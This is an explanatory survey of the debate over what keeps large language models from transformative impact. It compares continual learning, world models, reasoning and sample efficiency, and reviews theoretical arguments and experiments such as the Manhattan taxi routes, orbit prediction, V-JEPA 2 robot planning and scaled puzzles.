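# Rivals to continual learning as the main barrier to transformative AI

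## The continual-learning claim and its main rivals

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most current hopes and fears about it concern large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers disagree about what still keeps these models from having such a large effect. A popular answer is that they lack continual learning, the ability to make lasting improvements from experience after a system goes into use, without losing earlier skills. Others point to the models' limited grasp of the physical world, their weak reasoning, or the amount of data they need to learn anything. Some doubt that any one missing ability explains much of the gap.

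### How a language model learns, and when it stops

An LLM is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. The weights start out random. In pretraining, developers run trillions of tokens of text (words or parts of words) through the network. The network predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Developers then usually train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. After release, the weights normally stay fixed, even when users give the model new information.

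The main technical obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, according to Transformer's early-2026 explainer *Teaching AI to learn*. A network stores what it has learned across the same weights, so training on something new overwrites earlier learning. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large ones. Updating a model on every user's feedback would also create practical problems, because malicious users could corrupt it and well-meaning ones would gradually wear away its original training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has added that the results of safety tests done before release might no longer hold for a model that kept changing.

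A model in use can still learn in context, picking up a task from material in the prompt, but it retains what it learns only while that text remains in the context. Products extend this by saving notes from earlier conversations and feeding them back in, or by letting the model search a database. Developers can also train a small set of added weights while leaving the base model unchanged. This works for modest adjustments, as Transformer notes, but poorly for large new skills.

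### Patel's claim

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, gave the continual-learning claim its best-known form in a June 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building small LLM tools for the show to clean up transcripts, choose clips and draft essays passage by passage. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these jobs, but the score bothered him less than the fact that it did not rise. A human editor who starts at that level improves by noticing small things and working out what the audience likes, whereas Patel could only rewrite the models' instructions. He compared this to teaching saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and having the next one play from written notes on what went wrong.

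Patel acknowledged that models adapt within a session. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he describes rewriting a bad paragraph himself, after which the model's next suggestions were good. But the model lost that understanding when the session ended. Summaries only partly helped. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, condenses long sessions into a short text, and it would often undo an improvement that Patel had worked out with it earlier because the summary omitted the reason for the change.

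The testable claim is that a model that cannot build up lessons from feedback cannot replace an employee, however clever it is in one session. Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped then, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, though he moved his forecasts earlier in November 2026. He also expected AI's value to jump once someone solved the problem, since copies of one model could pool what each had learned in a different job.

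Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds a similar position but wants a bigger change. Patel wants an LLM that keeps learning after release, whereas Sutton thinks LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says the phrase "continual learning" is odd because "all learning is continual". He and a former student, Khurram Javed, have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience instead of human-made data. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant updating.

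### The rival diagnoses

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks the missing piece is a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, particularly after an action. LeCun, who left Meta to build such models at his company AMI Labs, grants that LLMs are useful and handle strings of symbols well. He denies that they will lead to real intelligence, according to Dina's report from a Paris conference, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He explained why in Seoul in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese account of a Korea Herald report. Predicting the next word works for programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, he argued, but most information about the real world is much less so. As evidence, he said that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a car that drives itself in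 all conditions, while any teenager learns to drive in a few hours. Because he concedes that LLMs work for code and mathematics, their success in those subjects does not count against his claim as he now states it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of neural networks since the 1990s, argues that the barrier is reasoning. A rule such as "to double a number, add it to itself" works for every number because it operates on a variable. Marcus argues that a network trained on examples relies on something closer to a sense of similarity, so its answers become less dependable as cases move away from the training data. His remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, such as code or logic. His claim is about reliability, meaning consistent success on repeated and slightly varied attempts, so a high average score does not refute it. The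 claim has also become harder to test because current models write and run code as they work, and a success may be due as much to the code as to the network.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now heads Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the most fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they do much worse on cases that differ from those in training. He was trying to explain why models pass hard tests but, when a user asks for a bug fix, introduce a second bug, and then bring back the first on the next request. He compared models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. A student who practices for only 100 hours and also does very well, he said, will probably have the better career.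 He added that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, but hardly why they learn mathematics and programming so well, and he suspects that people have a better way of learning. His position only partly rivals the continual-learning claim, because in the same interview he endorsed Patel's emphasis on continual learning and pictured a superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who knows little and goes out to learn a job.

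Years earlier, François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, had proposed a similar idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how hard the generalization was. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a system with unlimited data can become skilled without being able to generalize. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), Chollet said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

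The newest test in the series, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), applies the definition by counting the moves a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment and comparing that count with people's. This makes Chollet's claim the easiest of the rivals to check, and scores are already changing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in a setup that let it carry its own notes forward.

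Patel himself has moved toward this group. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that if a human-like learner were close, it would be pointless for laboratories to train skills into models one by one. By June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he had made sample efficiency, or how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, central to his argument. He estimated the gap between people and models at close to a million-fold for language. He argued that models have improved mainly because developers widened and improved the data, with hundreds of experts writing examples and grading guides for each skill.

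But he also argued that this does not matter for some office work. A developer trains once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so training can be very inefficient and still be worthwhile for tasks that many people do. This is in tension with the 2025 essay. The obstacle remains for work that nobody can prepare a model for in advance, and Patel thinks some jobs, including software engineering, involve such work every day.

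Others deny that continual learning deserves this attention. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested it was "not as difficult as it seems", and Transformer also quotes his colleague Sholto Douglas predicting a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues that further scaling will yield something indistinguishable from human continual learning without anyone having to invent it. In a comment on Patel's June 2026 essay at Dwarkesh Podcast, he also compared dwelling on continual learning and sample efficiency to building a career on fixing one's weaknesses, when the strengths of existing technology already make the coming models extremely transformative. Patel replied that the laboratories are right to keep scaling, but that the differences between models and people still show what remains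 to be solved. Several people on both sides run companies that depend on their being right, which is a reason to look for tests that do not rely on anyone's judgment.

### What "main barrier" requires

One difficulty is that people use the same facts to support different claims. LeCun, Sutskever and Patel all cite the example of a teenager learning to drive. LeCun takes it as evidence that machines lack a world model, Patel as evidence that they have poor sample efficiency, and Sutskever as a sign that people have a robust inner sense of how well they are doing. The example shows a gap between people and machines, but it doesn't help distinguish between these explanations.

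A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A model retrained every night on the day's work would learn continually, but it would still be useless as an employee if it needed ten thousand corrections where a new employee needs one. Patel's writing assistant picked up his preferences from one rewritten paragraph but lost them when the session closed. A model might also learn a firm's invoicing system in an afternoon and retain it permanently, yet still misfile one invoice in fifty, a different one on each run. A robot with fixed weights could predict very well how objects move but never retain where anything is kept in a particular kitchen.

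Some of the abilities would nonetheless help to provide others. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* collects several replies to the 2025 essay, including one by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt suggested that people learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and then learning a lot from that single event. Models are worse at both, but he saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. If that is right, human-level sample efficiency would provide much of what Patel asked for, though models would still need a way to store new lessons without damaging old ones. Continual learning would not provide sample efficiency, because a model could update every day and still need just as much data to learn.

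Calling an ability the main barrier to transformative AI implies that today's systems lack it, that transformation cannot happen without it, and that solving the other problems would not also produce it. Arguments in this debate tend to establish only the first claim. For continual learning, that claim is the easiest of the three to establish, because the models' weights stay fixed during use.

It is much less clear whether continual learning is necessary. Mowshowitz thinks that LLMs stuck at roughly their 2025 level, without continual learning, would still have a "transformational impact", because firms would rebuild their work around what the models can do. He also points out that the word has no agreed definition, and much of the disagreement seems to come from that. Patel denied that the models of the day would have a bigger effect than the internet. Mowshowitz's claim is much harder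 to defend if the bar is an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Greenblatt's objection does not depend on the definition. He wrote that AIs in mid-2025 could not match a human programmer given three hours, usually because of poor agency or confusion. Three hours is too short for learning on the job to matter much.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes that continual learning needs its own solution. He expects AI to automate programming first and then AI research, and the automated researchers would then solve continual learning within months. In that case, continual learning could be necessary for transformative AI but delay it very little. Automated researchers could also solve sample efficiency, which Patel described in June 2026 as the laboratories' actual plan. This approach fails if AI research itself requires the missing ability, a question Patel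 left for a later essay.

Put as predictions, the claims look roughly like this, though their holders have not all stated them in these terms:

| Claim | What is missing | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning (Patel in 2025, Sutton) | Lasting improvement from feedback after release | Models do single tasks well but do not replace employees; after six months in a job, a model works about as well as in its first week | Models with fixed weights and saved notes replace staff on a large scale |
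| World model (LeCun) | The ability to predict what an action will do in the physical world | Fast progress in code and mathematics, slow progress in robotics and driving | An LLM-based system handles unfamiliar physical tasks with little training, or office and research work alone transforms the economy |
| Dependable reasoning (Marcus) | Explicit symbols and rules | Failures on unfamiliar variants persist while average scores rise; hybrid systems beat pure networks | Networks without symbolic tools stay consistent on long, novel problems |
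| Sample efficiency and generalization (Sutskever, Chollet, Patel in 2026) | Learning from few examples and applying the lesson widely | Skill rises where developers pay for data and falls off elsewhere | Models match people's speed of learning in new environments without special preparation, or data collection alone automates most work |
| No single barrier (Amodei, Douglas, Lambert) | Nothing that needs a separate breakthrough | Continual learning arrives through scaling and ordinary engineering, or turns out not to be needed | Usefulness at work levels off while test scores keep climbing |

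## Arguments from theory: errors, extrapolation, prediction and data

LeCun, Marcus and Patel each argue from theory that the barrier lies in how LLMs work or how they learn. If any of these arguments is sound, making the models larger will not remove the barrier.

### Compounding errors

An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, argued that this dooms long answers. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

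P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. The same formula applies to the steps of a longer task. If e is 1%, a model gets through 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, and through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun's slide calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In a thread that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he grants that training can make e smaller, but not that it can eliminate the problem.

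The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that it applies only if errors are equally likely at every step, independent of one another, and permanent. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because a model can run tests, use a proof checker or reread its work. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time.

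On its own, that only postpones the decline, since the success rate is back to 37% at 1,000 steps. The decline stops if the system can recover from errors long after making them. Miranda suggests modeling the work as either on track or off track, with some chance of recovery at every step. If the work goes off track with probability 1% per step and recovers with probability 10%, it ends up on track about 91% of the time (10/11), however long the task is. Miranda proposes measuring how real systems' success rates fall with task length to see which model fits.

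Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme form of error correction in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. For each move, they gave a fresh LLM call only the information it needed, and they sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p and has only one wrong rival, voting picks the right one with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). At p = 99%, a lead of four votes cuts the error rate to about one in 100 million, so the system would finish the puzzle about 99% of the time. Their system did finish it without a mistake. However, the researchers divided the task into steps themselves, and voting fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one. For example, if a model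 misreads a contract clause in the same way every time, voting will select the misreading.

Errors are not independent either, which can make the problem worse than LeCun's formula implies. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with numbers attached and had them keep a running total, which required no outside knowledge or planning. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they compared in this test, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new ones, and larger models were no less prone to this. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches an argument that if each past error adds a little to the chance of the next, the error rate grows exponentially. But Sinha and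 colleagues found that earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason before they answer.

They also draw an optimistic conclusion from LeCun's formula. The number of steps a model completes half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e), or about 69 steps when e is 1% and 693 when it is 0.1%. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step therefore lets a model complete tasks ten times as long, which may partly explain why measured time horizons have grown so fast. *LEAD* (2026) is more cautious, since better single steps do not by themselves stop errors from compounding.

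LeCun's argument holds only for work in which mistakes are hard to notice, such as writing a business plan, whose flaws may not show for a year. In programming, a failed test exposes a bug within seconds.

### Extrapolation

Repair also requires that the model usually gets a single step right, which Marcus doubts for inputs unlike the training data.

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, asks what output 7 should give if 2 gives 2, 4 gives 4, 6 gives 6 and 8 gives 8. People say 7, but the examples fit equally well with a rule that copies even numbers and subtracts one from odd numbers, which gives 6. Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers, with one unit per digit. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) describes the five-digit version, which uses even numbers from 0 to 31 for training and odd numbers for the test. The networks copied some even numbers they had never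 seen, but they failed on every odd one. Given 15 (01111), for example, they returned 14 (01110), as Marcus recounts in *Deep Learning* (2018).

Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the correct value of the last output digit was always 0 during training, and the network learned to keep that unit off. It had learned to copy the other four digits, but each output unit has its own weights, so nothing carried over to the fifth. A person sees the same operation repeated five times, but the network had to learn each digit separately, and its training examples never included a 1 as the last digit. Marcus made the general point to Communications of the ACM that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function".

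Marcus's 1998 argument covered two older designs, feedforward and simple recurrent networks. *Extrapolation in NLP* reports that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every digit, does generalize to the odd numbers. LLMs also use the same weights at every position in a text, so the exact failure Marcus described in 1998 need not recur in them. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) proves that certain learners cannot generalize this kind of rule, but whether the proof applies depends on how the inputs are encoded. Marcus still thinks the general lesson holds, and he repeated it for LLMs in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM.

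The usual reply is that developers can widen the training data. Adding odd numbers to the training set would have solved Marcus's problem, and LLM developers do the equivalent on a huge scale. Marcus acknowledged this remedy in 2018 but expected it to help more with images than with language. Wider training data still leaves rare cases uncovered, and it makes his claim hard to test. Developers can respond to a failure by adding examples of that kind. If a model succeeds, a critic can say that something similar must have been in the data, and nobody can inspect trillions of tokens closely enough to be sure.

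Models can also write and run code. A one-line program copies any number, odd or even, because it operates on a variable, which Marcus said the networks could not do. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he answers that Anthropic's Claude Code is "plainly neurosymbolic", so its success supports his remedy. That seems fair. But if an ordinary LLM can learn to write the symbolic part itself, systems already on sale have much of what he said was missing, and it becomes harder to call its absence the main barrier now. The network must still recognize that a problem calls for a rule and write the right one, and it learned to do that from examples.

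### Predicting pixels and predicting summaries

LeCun's case for world models starts from a difference between text and video. An LLM handles uncertainty about the next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A model trained to output a single frame with the lowest average error per pixel does best by averaging the possible futures, which produces a blur. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) includes examples of this blur from 2016. Most of the detail in a video, such as the movement of leaves, is also impossible to predict and irrelevant to what an agent should do.

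LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper, proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead. It predicts an abstract summary of the missing or future data. His example is a video of a car approaching a fork in the road:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the frames before the fork (x) into a list of numbers (s_x). These might capture the car's position, direction and speed.
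2. A second encoder turns the frames after the fork (y) into another summary (s_y). It can leave out the trees and the texture of the sidewalk.
3. A predictor estimates s_y from s_x. It can also take in an action, and a variable z for whatever x does not determine, in this case whether the car goes left or right.
4. The loss is the distance between the predicted summary and the actual one, D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z)). Training adjusts the networks to reduce it, without ever comparing pixels.

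This loss has a trivial solution, called collapse, in which both encoders produce the same numbers for every video. The prediction is then always perfect, but the summaries contain no information about the video. LeCun's 2022 paper therefore adds that each summary should preserve as much information about its input as possible. It also limits the information in z, because otherwise the predictor could copy the answer from z.

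Enforcing these conditions has been difficult. Earlier JEPAs relied on devices such as a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder that acts as a teacher. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces these devices with a single penalty. During training, the method projects the summaries of a batch of images onto many random directions and checks whether the values along each direction follow a standard bell curve. If they did so in every direction, the summaries would form a round cloud, spread equally in all directions. The penalty therefore rules out identical summaries, which would form a single point. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that the round shape is the best choice when nobody knows in advance what the summaries will be used for.

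A year later, *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) found that the penalty can miss a partial collapse. The check accepted 90% of batches of 256 summaries that used only 32 of the 64 available dimensions. Larger batches helped, but more directions did not. Das and Chaudhari also argue that the round cloud is too strict a target, since ambiguous images should get summaries of smaller magnitude. On ImageNet-1k, a standard image collection, their own penalty matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. Preventing collapse looks like an engineering problem on which researchers are making quick progress, though they have not settled on a method.

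A JEPA that takes actions as input can also plan. The system encodes the current camera image and an image of the goal as summaries. It then proposes a series of actions, predicts the summary that would result, and measures how far this is from the summary of the goal. It adjusts the actions to minimize this distance, carries out the first one, and repeats the process with a new camera image. A new goal requires a new target image but no new training. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, controls robot arms in this way. In his 2026 slides, LeCun contrasts this with agents built on LLMs, which he says go straight from a situation to an action and cannot predict its effects.

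His formula also applies to his own planner. When it plans ten actions ahead, its predictor has to work from its own output nine times, so its errors compound. The planner limits this by taking a new observation after each action, which is the same kind of remedy that helps LLMs.

The best reply to LeCun is that generative video models may learn how things move too. Newer ones sample one possible future instead of averaging them all, which removes most of the blur. Many also compress each frame before predicting the next, although they keep enough detail to redraw it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained Dreamer 4 (2025) on 2,500 hours of Minecraft video. An agent that practiced only inside this model learned to obtain diamonds in the game, which takes thousands of steps. So a model that reproduces the picture can be good enough to plan with, at least in a game. Predicting every detail may still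 waste a lot of computation in a messier world, but that is a weaker claim than saying it does not work.

The dispute also depends on what counts as a world model. In his 2026 slides, LeCun defines it as a predictor that takes actions as input and works "in abstract representation space", and he explicitly excludes simulators and video generators. Under that definition, no video generator could be evidence against his view, whatever it had learned. Under a broader definition, where a world model is anything that predicts the effects of actions, an LLM that correctly predicts what a command will do to a computer's files has one, at least for computers. A useful test would compare how much data each kind of system needs to learn the same physical task, regardless of definition.

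### The data gap

In a June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that models learn from "close to a million fold" more language than people do. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 at 100 trillion. It reaches a million at 200 trillion, so Patel's figure is at the top of the range.

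Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain is very large. Patel puts it at 100 trillion synapses, against roughly 5 trillion parameters (another word for weights) in a frontier model. Could size explain the gap? He argues that it cannot, using the scaling law from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study by Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's prediction error on text, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

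The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. A developer with a fixed amount of computation gets the lowest error where a 1% increase in N would help exactly as much as a 1% increase in D. This happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The parameter term is then β/α times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let N grow without limit, so that the parameter term disappears. A smaller data set D′ gives the same error as before if

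B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

and therefore

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

Even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed only by a factor of about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. Setting both exponents to 0.35 gives about seven, so the exact constants matter little. The balance between model size and data matters more, and the 8.5 figure assumes the best balance. Developers often train smaller models on extra data because small models are cheaper to run. For such a model, if the parameter term is three times the data term, the factor rises to about 140. This is still far below 50,000, so Patel's conclusion holds for models that follow this law. The calculation is weak evidence about other training methods, and Patel infers that people are on a different curve.

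The comparison with people is less secure than the algebra. One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the genome, at a few gigabytes at most, is far too small to store a trained network, since a frontier model takes up terabytes. He thinks evolution supplied a good learning method and good goals for learning. But a small amount of built-in structure can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, and people also bring years of experience to any new task. In a video game experiment, players became much slower when the designers hid familiar cues.

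Sensory data is a more serious problem for the ratio. In his 2024 slides, LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has received 50 times as much data as an LLM, nearly all of it through the eyes. In his 2026 slides, he assumed one byte per second for each optic nerve fiber instead of ten, and a larger training set for the LLM, which made the two totals roughly equal. Patel himself estimates that sensory experience up to adulthood amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Counting 10 to 100 billion would shrink the ratio to between 100 and 10,000. He answers that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent with much less of this data. That shows people can do without a particular sense, but blind people still hear, touch and move, so sensory experience as a whole may still contribute a lot.

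Models can also learn quickly after pretraining. An LLM can often use an unfamiliar programming library correctly after reading the documentation once. Patel's strongest counterargument is that people need much less practice than models to learn larger skills. An educated person does not need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, and a student may do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas reinforcement learning has a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. This comparison is fairer, because both learners start with a broad education. Even so, it measures how much data developers use, which may be more than the models need. For example, training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text each time. Developers have had little reason to use less text, because text from the web has been plentiful.

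Finally, the scaling law measures error in predicting text, and people are bad at that. By 2022, LLMs were better than people at guessing the next token. A person with 200 million words of experience can do a job but would predict text much less accurately than a frontier model. The factor of 8.5 is a saving in data at equal prediction error, while the factor of 50,000 or more compares learners that differ greatly in prediction error and in what they can do. Patel's comparison of the two factors shows that size alone is unlikely to make a model learn as people do, but it does not show how much data a model would need to do a person's job. Direct comparisons of people and models on unfamiliar tasks, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, are better evidence on that question.

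## Experiments that isolate one ability

When a model fails at a real job, it is often hard to tell which ability it lacked. In a simple enough environment, researchers know all the rules and can vary one thing at a time.

### Maps and orbits

LeCun's diagnosis raises the question of whether a network that only predicts the next item in a sequence also learns how the world described by the sequence works. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with taxi routes in Manhattan. They trained transformers, the type of network used in LLMs, to predict the next turn. Each training example gave a start, a destination and the turns between them. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks through the streets.

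On trips it had not seen, the shortest-route model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the model's chosen turns with other legal ones. Without detours, 99% of its routes were valid. Detours at 1% of turns cut this to 69%, and detours at 10% of turns cut it to 8%. The random-walk model did far better, with 74% of its routes still valid after detours at 75% of turns. But when the researchers drew the map that its routes implied, some streets ran in impossible directions or passed over others. They concluded that the models were very far from having learned the real street map.

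Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and concluded instead that the model had a good map and used it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from this activity when the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activity to place the taxi at another intersection, the model usually chose the right turn for the new location.

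The model's weakness was keeping track of its place on the map. It represents about 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal activity, so their representations overlap. Late in a long trip, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can replace it. Training almost never included that situation. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of long trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success with forced detours rose only from 63% to 72%.

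The shortest-route model did have a poor map. The same method reliably identified the taxi's position at only 12.7% of intersections. A model the same size as the random-walk model, but trained on slightly varied shortest routes, reached 17.1%, so the training data mattered more than size. Training only on efficient routes gives a model few examples of recovering from a wrong turn.

Beckmann and colleagues also tested a training method that comes close to LeCun's proposal, in which the network predicts its own next internal state as well as the next turn. In a smaller model, this raised the share of street connections they could read from its activity from 82% to 95%, but success with detours barely changed, from 77.5% to 78.5%. Teoh and colleagues, who developed the method in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), found that adding layers to the network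 substantially improved results on the taxi task, while widening them hardly helped.

Sequence prediction gave a worse result on planetary orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, and used software to search for the formula that best matched its answers. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The software instead found formulas that made no physical sense, with terms such as the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and the formula was different for each of five samples of solar systems. When the researchers gave a comparison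 model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could predict orbits fairly well without representing that mass. This could explain why a formula had the wrong masses, but not why three of the five formulas left out distance altogether.

Both studies show that accurate prediction does not guarantee a usable model of the world, but they don't show that LLMs lack one. The networks tested were much smaller than today's LLMs and were trained on only one kind of sequence, whereas an LLM's training data includes Newton's law many times, and an LLM can write a program that applies it. The taxi study also shows that a network trained on varied data can learn a good map without switching to LeCun's kind of architecture.

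### Planning with a robot arm

The most direct test of LeCun's own design is V-JEPA 2, the Meta system that plans by predicting summaries of future camera images. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze that network and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of the arm's movements. The robot videos included failed attempts and were not labeled with the task the arm was supposed to do.

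The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, which learned to imitate robot movements from over a million recorded examples, and with Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. They fine-tuned both on the same collection of robot data, but tested Cosmos only in the second laboratory.

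| Task | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2 also planned faster, taking 16 seconds per action compared with four minutes for Cosmos, even though it considered ten times as many candidate actions. That makes it about 150 times faster per candidate. A single pick-and-place would have taken over an hour with Cosmos.

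These results support LeCun's argument that predicting every visual detail wastes computation, but the comparison is rough. Each figure comes from ten attempts per laboratory, and V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing an object than at just grasping one, which should be easier. The systems also differed in size and training data, and V-JEPA 2's own developers adapted Cosmos to control a robot, apparently for the first time. Octo dates from 2024 and Cosmos from early 2025, so we can't infer much about current rivals from either.

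V-JEPA 2 also needed a lot of help. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave it images of two intermediate stages as well as the final one, and it moved from one goal to the next after a fixed number of steps. A robot that needs a picture of each stage of a task would not replace many workers. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. Assran and colleagues report that as plans get longer, prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

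V-JEPA 2 also outperformed an LLM-based system at anticipating what a person in a kitchen will do one second later. The right action was among V-JEPA 2's top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, against 27.6% for the LLM-based system, which had eight times as many parameters. This suggests that training on video teaches something about everyday actions that LLMs of that period had not learned, although V-JEPA 2 was less accurate when predicting further ahead.

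### Puzzles that grow

If Marcus's diagnosis is right, models should fail when a familiar kind of problem becomes larger than the examples they learned from. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, appeared to show this failure. The researchers used the Tower of Hanoi and puzzles about moving checkers, stacking blocks and crossing a river, and made each puzzle harder by adding pieces. They compared models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that do not, such as DeepSeek's V3.

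On small puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, reasoning helped. On the largest, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. Marcus took this as a new case of the failure to extrapolate that he had described in 1998.

But accuracy can fall to zero even when a model understands the puzzle. Towers of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake would finish the 1,023 moves for ten disks about 36% of the time. With twelve disks, which take 4,095 moves, it would finish less than 2% of the time. This would look like a collapse on a graph, even though the model's accuracy on each move hadn't changed. The result fits LeCun's argument about compounding errors at least as well as it fits Marcus's.

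*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, raises other objections. Listing every move for a large puzzle can take more text than a model can produce, so a model may know the method and still score zero. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat that holds three, for example, the usual version is impossible for six or more pairs of people. Another objection is that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. Towers of Hanoi takes many moves, but each follows from a simple rule, whereas a river crossing takes fewer moves but more search.

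The impossible puzzles should not count. The output limit affects only the largest puzzles, so it does not explain failures on puzzles whose solutions fit well within it. The reply weakens the case for a basic limit on reasoning, but it does not show that the models reasoned well.

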